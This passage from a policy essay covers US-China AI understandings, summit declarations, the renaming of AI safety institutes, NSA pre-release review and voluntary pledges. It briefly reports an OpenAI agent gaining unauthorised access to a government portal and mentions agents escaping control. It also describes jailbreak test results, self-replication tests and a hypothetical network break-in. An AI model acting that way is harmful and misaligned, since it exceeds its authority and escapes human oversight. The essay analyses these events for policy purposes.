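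Congress can also legislate. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Such a statute would be harder to waive or rewrite than Directive 3000.09. It would also put part of Anthropic's disputed limit into law, where the Pentagon says such decisions belong. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reported that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final bill.

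## What have rival governments committed themselves to on AI?

National AI laws mostly don't cover armies and intelligence agencies, so any outside limit on them would have to come from other governments. Since 2023, governments have endorsed declarations at four international AI summits, and the United States and China have announced several understandings. None of these is a treaty. The latest US-China understanding, on military decisions, may exist only as American officials' account of a conversation.

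### Four summit declarations

| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Firmest undertaking | Language on danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | To support shared research on the risks of the most advanced models, and to meet again | Possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | To develop proposals, before the next summit, on when a model's risks become severe | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evasion of human oversight |
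| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India, without the US or Britain | To cooperate on AI in the public interest and study its effects on work and energy | "Safe" as one adjective in a list |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the US, Britain and China | None beyond voluntary frameworks for sharing tools and knowledge | "Risk" and "safety" disappear; "secure" remains |

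The Bletchley signatories promised to do research and keep talking. They also agreed that companies building the most capable models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but placed no duty on those companies. Nobody agreed to stop or delay anything, and outsiders received no right to check.

The ministers in Seoul came closest to making a promise specific enough for outsiders to check. They said they would work on thresholds, meaning levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer took precautions, and that they intended to have proposals before the Paris summit. The Paris statement contains no thresholds. The governments faced no penalty for missing the date, and few people outside the field noticed.

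France shifted its summit's focus to investment, jobs and the environment, and US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The American and British governments both declined to sign the summit's statement. Britain said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Neither government had to take a formal step to leave the process, which Britain had started. Because signing required so little of governments, the refusals were more informative than the sixty or so endorsements.

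India then organised its summit around "impact", especially on countries with few chips and no leading laboratory. Their governments could reasonably regard the dangers discussed at Bletchley as a worry for rich countries, and be more concerned about their own access to the technology. The broader subject and softer wording brought the United States back. Michael Kratsios, who led its delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still endorse the Delhi text because the text sets no binding rules.

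The word "safety" had bound no government, so dropping it removed no binding commitment. The most useful results of Bletchley also continued after the wording changed. They include a scientific report on AI risks, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose second edition appeared shortly before the Delhi summit. But the Delhi text gives critics of unsafe AI very little to quote, whereas the Helsinki Final Act helped dissidents because it contained sentences they could quote at their governments. Critics accused Bletchley of safety-washing in 2023, but that accusation fits Delhi poorly because governments that barely mention safety are not advertising it, even if they are neglecting it.

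### Nuclear weapons and a dialogue announced twice

The clearest and narrowest promise on AI between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

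The promise keeps humans in control of the decision to launch but doesn't cover the information behind it. If a president ordered retaliation because a faulty AI system had falsely reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. The promise probably added little for the United States, which had made a similar declaration with Britain and France in 2022. China had not previously made such a commitment jointly with Washington. Biden had two months left in office, and nothing obliged his successor to repeat the promise.

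American and Chinese officials held a first round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans called them "candid and constructive" and the Chinese "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Two years later, Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese government report of 19 May 2026. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum by DigiChina at Stanford University, specialists were unsure how promising the new channels were.

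The dialogue was announced again when Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. This time the governments added a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Beijing listed both among the results in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The American wording, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is nearly the same, but the small differences are worth noticing:

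- The Americans wrote that the two countries "established" the dialogue, while the Chinese text has them agreeing "on the establishment" of it.
- The next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.
- The American text refers throughout to "Super Intelligence", the Chinese text to "AI".

The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry, in a statement carried by Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The two governments left the same meeting with different accounts of whether they had agreed even on a name, though the name itself has little bearing on safety.

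Both texts are precise enough to show whether the exchange happens on time, but neither defines an incident. If a laboratory's agents broke into a foreign company, for instance, the government would have to decide whether to report it and how soon. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, suggested future talks might produce protocols for AI agents that escape control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. That agenda is sensible, but it was not yet a commitment.

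According to the Chinese list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but they set no date.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026 in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had reached an agreement on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He described its contents in three ways:

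- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI;
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

If an army sent out a small drone that found and attacked a single vehicle without asking anyone, it would break a rule about "any military decisions" but might comply with a rule about major actions. If the rule covers only the launch of an operation, a general could approve the plan on Monday and leave the machines to choose targets for the rest of the week. The word "involved" is also weak, since even the Pentagon's loosely worded directive on autonomous weapons requires somebody to exercise judgment.

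The Chinese account differs in substance. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The reported remarks on AI do not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same phrase at the White House in September, so Beijing's account records an existing Chinese position, whereas Bessent described a new agreement.

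Both accounts could be honest. Xi may have privately agreed to something his officials preferred not to publish, particularly about the army. Or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a specific commitment on military operations. He had some reason to present it that way, because the trip produced mostly agreements to keep talking, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

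Trump gave yet another version. He announced "joint guardrails" on AI, to be set by "the two of us", because the technology "may be too super". This was a change, as he had long argued that regulation would help China, but KJZZ found no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump also told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, reported that the White House had not answered a request for comment on the agreement.

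Neither the United States nor China had explained by 28 November how their understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). No agreed text appears to be public, and it is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

In February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments at a conference on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a written declaration on its responsible use. The American and Chinese governments attended but declined to endorse it. Governments can have good reasons for rejecting a particular text, but a spoken understanding leaves each of them free to decide later what it meant.

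### Conduct in the same weeks

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. Chinese companies that cannot buy the chips have been renting time on them in other countries. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China will need American licences, and existing suppliers have 90 days to obtain them, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War*. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts American companies running data centres there.

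The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met (Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). Singh cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If the estimate is right and the rule works, the rule would slow Chinese AI more than anything the two presidents discussed.

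The chip rule has defined terms, named countries, a deadline and penalties under existing export law, whereas the Shenzhen understanding has three competing wordings. Bessent's department was behind both, since the Commerce Department said it had written the rule at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council. A government can write an export rule alone but needs its rival's consent for an agreement, so the comparison is not entirely fair to the diplomats. Still, the American government can evidently write precise AI rules when it wants to, as it did here to restrain China.

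The rule did not break any promise to Beijing on AI, and Washington has a security argument for it. Bessent said that Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that American laboratories offered the best defence as long as they stayed at the frontier. He treated the agreement to keep humans involved as separate from the AI race, saying it had "nothing to do with competition". He is right that two rivals can compete over chips and still both refuse to let a machine start a war, but the separation is harder to maintain for weapons whose advantage lies in reacting faster than a person can. On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, Frudd reported. The command could still keep a human involved in every major operation, but its creation makes what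 counts as "involved" much more important.

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Joint guardrails between two countries are compatible with that position because no international body would oversee them. China's foreign ministry, by contrast, wants the United Nations to have the central role, Yeni Şafak reported.

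Beijing has not offered to slow down either. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for the leading developers to pace their work. ChinaTechNews reported that Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States, while Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. The tone later softened, and Xi proposed that the two countries guard together against malicious uses of AI. That proposal is compatible with China building more capable systems as quickly as it can, as is a sincere wish to keep AI under human control.

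Beijing's response to the chip rule was more concrete than anything it published about AI safety. Its foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times.

### The case for a telephone line

One can defend these arrangements without claiming that they restrain anyone. In *Before the first AI crisis*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) acknowledge that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. The rest of the commentary's title says that "Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking", and rivals can acquire that habit without trusting each other's intentions.

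The precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but went on building nuclear weapons. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Six-Day War in June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the aircraft were attacking Egypt, a Soviet ally. A 1972 agreement went further and set rules for how the two navies should behave when their ships met, but it did not limit how many ships either could have.

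An AI incident could create the same kind of confusion. ChinaTechNews notes that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June 2026. If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether they were seeing a malfunction at an American company or an attack by the American state. A message from Washington might have stopped them from retaliating for an accident.

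But Washington would also have a reason to call a deliberate attack an accident, so the other side could not rely on its assurance alone. The line would work better if the caller could also send evidence, such as records of the agent's actions, or shut the agent down while the other side watched. The published texts do not provide for either.

A hotline is also useless if nobody answers it. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In 2022, Beijing suspended several military talks to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Talks that one side can withhold as a punishment are likely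 to stop during a crisis, when both sides most need them. Defenders of the hotline can reply that this history is a reason to build the habit now, while relations are warm, and to have the hotline run by technical staff who will still answer when ministers refuse.

Shared testing has similar attractions. In November 2024, the safety institutes of nine countries and the EU formed an international network, and they have since run the same tests on the same models to see whether their results agree. Each country can learn whether its methods miss dangers that others find, for example in another language, without promising to build less. China is outside the network, so the two leading rivals do not yet cooperate in this way. Sharing tests between them would be awkward for the most serious dangers, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon contains information about making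 the weapon.

These benefits are modest. A hotline makes it less likely that one side will misread an accident, and shared tests make it more likely that somebody finds a fault before release, but neither reduces the pressure to release early. Governments can fairly describe these measures as protection against misunderstanding, but they exaggerate when they present them as control over AI.

### What could anyone check?

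The meetings are easy to verify, because both governments would have to attend. Each could also test the incident channel at any time. Washington and Moscow sent test messages over their hotline every hour, which showed that the equipment worked and was staffed. Outsiders would learn less unless the governments published a record. Whether a government reports all its incidents is much harder to verify, because its rival would not know about the ones it hid.

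An institute can check the results of a shared, published test by rerunning it and comparing the scores when both sides have access to the same model. This doesn't work for secret military models, which are the ones the Shenzhen understanding concerns.

Human involvement in military decisions is the hardest part to verify. Cold War inspectors could count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same as one that does not, and an army can change one into the other with a software update. Even a complete record of an officer approving every strike would not show whether he considered each one or approved it without thinking. The nuclear promise is also hard to verify, because both countries closely guard the details of how they would order a launch. Each side could build some confidence by describing its procedures, training observers from the other country or letting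 them watch an exercise, though an army can behave differently when observers are present.

The American and Chinese texts on AI also set no penalty for a breach, and no court could impose one. The two governments can hurt each other with export controls, Washington's on chips and Beijing's on minerals such as gallium and germanium. Beijing suspended a ban on sending those minerals to the United States. Both governments use these controls as bargaining tools in their trade dispute, but neither has said it would use them if the other let a machine launch an attack, which it would first have to detect.

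The weak penalties for breaking a promise matter less for the nuclear one, since probably no American or Chinese leader wants software to start a nuclear war. The temptation to let software decide is stronger with smaller and faster weapons, especially in a war where communications with human operators keep failing. A promise limited to "major" actions leaves out most of those weapons, which makes it easier to keep but less useful.

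Either government could easily abandon its commitments. The Straits Times reported that Trump assured Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would have no trouble while both men remained in power. Trump has two years left in office, and neither man's successor would be bound by what they said to each other. An American statute would remain in force after they left office, but Frudd reported in November that Congress had passed neither of the bills on human control of military AI that Senator Kelly introduced in June.

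## Can capability and security work be passed off as safety work?

Governments that promise their rivals very little still test AI models at home, and they generally describe the testing as safety or security work. Safety-washing by relabelling, which Ren and colleagues measured in companies' benchmark scores, can happen here too. A state relabels when it counts work that mainly adds to its own power, or to its companies' lead, as protection for the public.

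### One test, two uses

Testing a model for a dangerous skill also shows what that skill could do for whoever controls the model. Suppose a developer gives an intelligence agency early access to a new model. The agency's staff build an isolated copy of a water utility's network, switch off the model's refusals to learn what someone who stole it could do, and tell it to take control of the pumps. The model succeeds in 30 of 100 runs.

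If the agency shares the results, the public benefits, because the developer can block the kinds of request that led to a break-in and the utility can repair the flaws the model exploited. But the agency has also learned how often the model breaks into such a network and which methods work. If a foreign utility runs the same software, the agency has the start of a plan to attack it.

The two uses conflict most directly over individual flaws. Fixing a flaw protects everyone who runs the software, including an intelligence agency's targets. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for its own use. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American classified systems, reportedly kept one Windows flaw for about five years. Hackers leaked the NSA's tool for exploiting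 it, and others used that tool in the May 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals.

The American and British governments are both open about the double purpose. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to assess how advanced models might serve both defensive and offensive cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service. Britain's AI Security Institute works with the defence ministry's science laboratory to assess models' "dual-use scientific capabilities", as Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee. The testing can be honest and useful, but the number of tests is a poor measure of safety, because the 100 runs would look the same in an annual report whether the agency had warned the utility about the flaws or kept them to itself.

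### Britain's institute changes its name

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. According to eWeek, its goal was to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wrote to the committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, though Kyle pointed to other programmes on bias in his department, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge.

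The official account is a little inconsistent. The UK government's press release announcing the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but it also described a new team and subjects the institute would not cover. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security from the start. He had a point about its practice, since its first test results, in May 2024, covered cyberattacks, chemical and biological knowledge, autonomous agents and how easily safeguards could be bypassed, but its stated remit had been wider.

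Work on models that might escape human control also continued. In his letter, Kyle repeated the warning in Yoshua Bengio's international report that risks may come from the models themselves, not only from people who misuse them. In April 2025 the institute published RepliBench, which tests whether AI agents have the skills to copy themselves onto other computers. That July it launched a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend.

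The renaming therefore looks more like a reduction in scope than a new label for the same work, and ministers announced the narrower scope openly. People worried about biased welfare software can still question whether a competition for fairness projects replaces an institute with access to unreleased models.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, welcomed signs that the government's institute might investigate military uses of AI. But she warned that superficial scrutiny "under the banner of security" could clear such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluation insulated from industry partnerships. On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services and to help the economy grow. A separate government unit made the agreement, but it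 gave ministers a reason to hope for the success of a company whose models their institute tests.

### The American centre

President Joe Biden's administration set up an American AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he in effect accused his predecessors of a kind of washing, complaining that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

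Much of the mandate survived. The centre stayed inside NIST, relied on voluntary agreements with developers and led unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and the state of international competition, guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, and help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. Resisting foreign regulation and dominating standards are trade policy, and neither requires testing models.

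Observers disagreed about what the change meant. MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025), writing from Harvard, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness.

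The centre's September 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, supports both readings. When testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anyone choosing a model would want to know that. But the report also compared performance, cost and adoption, and Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates. A government gives up nothing by publishing a rival's faults, so the report would have been better evidence of a commitment to safety if it had been equally unwelcome to an American company.

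In November 2026, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models that year, and that Congress had been asking why since August. The centre had fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. Its budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It also had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) noted that in May the centre had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to those with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a lack of models to test does not explain why the reports stopped.

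Two former officials told AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions, but pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and a risk report he had commissioned from his advisers.

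### Review before release

Responsibility for judging the most capable models has moved towards the NSA. The change followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was so good at breaking into computers that only a few organisations would get it. Senator Mark Warner later quoted the NSA's head as saying that the tool had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Persuasion's *We Need An AI Regulator* repeats the remark and notes that experts later qualified it, but still attributes the administration's new interest in regulation to security officials with serious concerns.

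Trump had planned to sign an order on 21 May but withdrew it that day. He said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a revised version twelve days later. The Next Web reported that the earlier draft had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, while Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm note, found the signed order similar to the withdrawn one.

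The signed order starts with a classified benchmark of models' cyber skills. The NSA's director decides whether a model's skills make it a "covered frontier model" (Federal Register, 2026). The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order's stated justification, quoted by DLA Piper (2026), is that the new capabilities "introduce new national security considerations" requiring coordination between agencies.

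Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished, but did not disclose the framework, the testing metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework by 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

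There is a good reason to classify the benchmark itself. If the NSA published its test attacks, hostile governments would learn which ones it considers hard, and developers could train their models to hide the relevant skills. That reason is much weaker for the scheme's rules on who submits what and when. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified benchmark but objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances check the NSA's assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials give early access to the companies that most need to defend themselves or to the ones they favour.

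Hatheway argued in May, while the order was still a proposal, that reviewing a model is not meaningful oversight if the review has no consequences. Under a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA and generally could not release them without carrying out its recommendations. The review would then have consequences, but an intelligence agency would still be in charge of it.

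### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed a voluntary order, the Commerce Department used a compulsory power to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered people inside the United States too, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026). In late June, the department let the company provide Mythos 5 to a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls.

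Anthropic said publicly that the government's reason was that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. The company replied that the jailbreak was narrow and the risks no different from those of models already on sale. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the concerns with the White House. Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and also builds its own models, so Jassy could have been acting as a worried partner, a competitor or both.

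The protective reading has some support. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*. A rule based on nationality is an odd remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one too. But export controls, which restrict what foreigners may receive, including foreigners living in the United States, may have been the only power officials had ready. It is harder to explain why they left other models alone if Anthropic was right that the risks were the same.

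The directive makes little sense as industrial policy. It took an American company's best products off the market and cut off allies who were using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called it "baffling" because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on advanced chips for China. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", and allies who share his view will buy less American AI.

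The remaining reading is that the government wanted control over a company that had defied it. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon's supply chain designation in court. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, conceded that the company had invited heavy regulation but called the directive a significant escalation in the "politicization of AI". According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said afterwards that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. He was using a researchers' term, and he could have meant only blocking foreign hackers, or he could have meant obedience to the government of the day.

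The evidence is consistent with a real security concern that officials handled with a power created for other purposes and no published standard. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that policymakers have hurried to restrain developers while the state's own power to punish them has few clear limits. No AI statute sets thresholds for using that power or requires officials to publish their reasons. He thinks this endangers constitutionally protected expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but how far that protection extends to access to an AI model is unsettled.

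One can accept Londoño's point about limits without sharing Cato's general dislike of regulation. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts", according to a statement in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Secrecy about the jailbreak might have been necessary while the jailbreak still worked, but it became harder to defend once Anthropic added its safeguards.

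### Is national leadership a safety policy?

The US administration's declared aim is "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance, and much of this would be consistent if, as it maintains, dominance makes the country safer. Bessent argued for keeping American laboratories at the frontier because the best models help their owners find flaws before an enemy does. On this view, other countries also tend to adopt the leader's products and standards, so its safeguards spread with them, whereas a rival's models might contain hidden backdoors. A leader would also have time for testing that two laboratories in a close race lack.

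Some safety advocates have made parts of the same case. In Tech Brew's *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns*, Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund described chip export controls and support for American chipmaking as steps towards AI safety. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute listed a "strategic advantage over China" alongside preventing catastrophic risks. Tech Brew noted that such groups were using terms the Trump administration would like, so they may have said these things partly to persuade it.

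A lead makes safety testing easier only if somebody uses the spare time for testing, so the argument can be checked against how a government uses its lead. Suppose an American laboratory is six months ahead of its nearest rival. A one-month safety review would leave it five months ahead. A government that values the lead for safety should be willing to accept that delay, and a longer one when the lead is longer, while a government that simply wants to win would treat every delay as a loss. It would also ignore the danger that its own speed makes the rival hurry, which shrinks the lead.

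The record on that test is mixed. Trump withdrew an order on 21 May because it might get in the way of the lead, which suggests that he was unwilling to give up any of it. He then signed a voluntary version. The June directive did involve some loss for the United States, as it took two leading American models off the market for over two weeks. But Anthropic bore most of that loss, and the administration was already in dispute with it. A similar delay imposed on a favoured company would be stronger evidence.

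### Signs an outsider can look for

Publication is the easiest sign to check, and the most telling publications are those that embarrass the government or its own country's companies. Britain's institute kept publishing research after it was renamed, including a December 2025 report on trends across two years of tests, while the American centre has stopped publishing. Secrecy can protect the public when a result describes a working attack, but a government could still publish how many models it tested, how many failed and what officials did next.

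Who receives the knowledge also matters. In February 2025 the British government promised to share its institute's research with allies, according to Parallel Parliament (2025). A method for keeping a model under human control would be safe to share even with a rival, because the rival's model is less dangerous to everybody when it is controlled. A government will share a catalogue of attacks less freely. If it refuses to share any of its "safety" work with a rival, much of that work is probably meant to gain an advantage.

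A harder test is whether a bad result can stop the state's own programme. A tester that can delay a company's chatbot but not an army's targeting system protects the public only from companies. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. One clause, quoted by Hendrix, requires that no company be able to disable or degrade an AI system on which American personnel depend for their missions. An army could reasonably want this in a war, but it removes one possible check. The memorandum also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. If the update let independent testers suspend a failing military system, that would be strong evidence that safety requirements apply to the state as well.

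Spending is the crudest sign. The Pentagon requested about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, more than a thousand times the American testing centre's $10 million. That ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities, because much of the Pentagon's money buys drones and other vehicles, which cost far more than tests. The NSA's spending on its benchmark is also secret. Changes within one budget are more informative than comparisons between agencies. If a government doubles its spending on military AI while its spending on finding and fixing the technology's faults stays flat, its safety work has not grown, even if it calls both "security".

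## Do voluntary pledges delay binding rules or prepare them?

A voluntary pledge affects what legislators do later, and the seriousness of a washing charge depends on the direction of that effect. A company's empty pledge does damage if it persuades people that they don't need a law, but even an insincere one may be useful if it supplies the wording and habits for a later law.

### How a pledge can displace a law

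Voluntary pledges can displace binding rules by reducing demand for them. An industry faces criticism and some risk of legislation, so its companies promise to do part of what a law would require. Voters, campaigners and officials then feel less need for the law, and legislators gain less by passing it. The companies avoid the rest of what the law would have required.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether firms' voluntary environmental programmes weaken the demand for binding rules. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

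The result for officials and activists is the most worrying, since people who follow an issue closely might be expected to be harder to placate than voters. But the experiments measured what people asked for, and a law can still pass when demand for it falls. People who want less regulation after firms have cut their pollution may also be reasoning well. They are mistaken only if the programme does less than they believe. Other evidence is thin. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports that scholars had generally not asked whether companies' voluntary measures change what voters want from government.

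Companies have reason to exploit this effect. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) presents a mathematical model of a firm, activists who can boycott it and a government that may regulate it. Without an active regulator, the firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott, which benefits the activists. With one, the firm restrains itself to forestall a law, and the activists continue their boycott to make a law more likely. Self-regulation in the model saves administrative costs but leads to delays, according to a summary of the paper.

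A little arithmetic shows how much delay a pledge can cause before it does more harm than good. Suppose an unregulated technology does one unit of harm a year until a law stops it. Let *q* be the yearly chance of a law without a pledge, *r* the chance with one, and *s* the share of the harm that the pledge prevents in the meantime. On average,

harm before the law, without a pledge = 1/*q*

harm before the law, with a pledge = (1 − *s*)/*r*

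The pledge reduces total harm if

*r*/*q* > 1 − *s*

Suppose that without a pledge, a law has a 25% chance of passing each year, and that each year without a law brings one unit of harm. The expected harm is then 4 units. If a pledge prevents a fifth of the harm but lowers the yearly chance of a law to 22%, the expected harm falls to about 3.6 units. If the pledge lowers the chance to 15%, the expected harm rises to about 5.3 units. The break-even point is 20%. An empty pledge prevents no harm directly, so it increases the expected harm if it makes a law any less likely and reduces it only if it makes a law more likely. The calculation assumes that the pledge doesn't affect what the law contains, although it can.

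### How a pledge can prepare one

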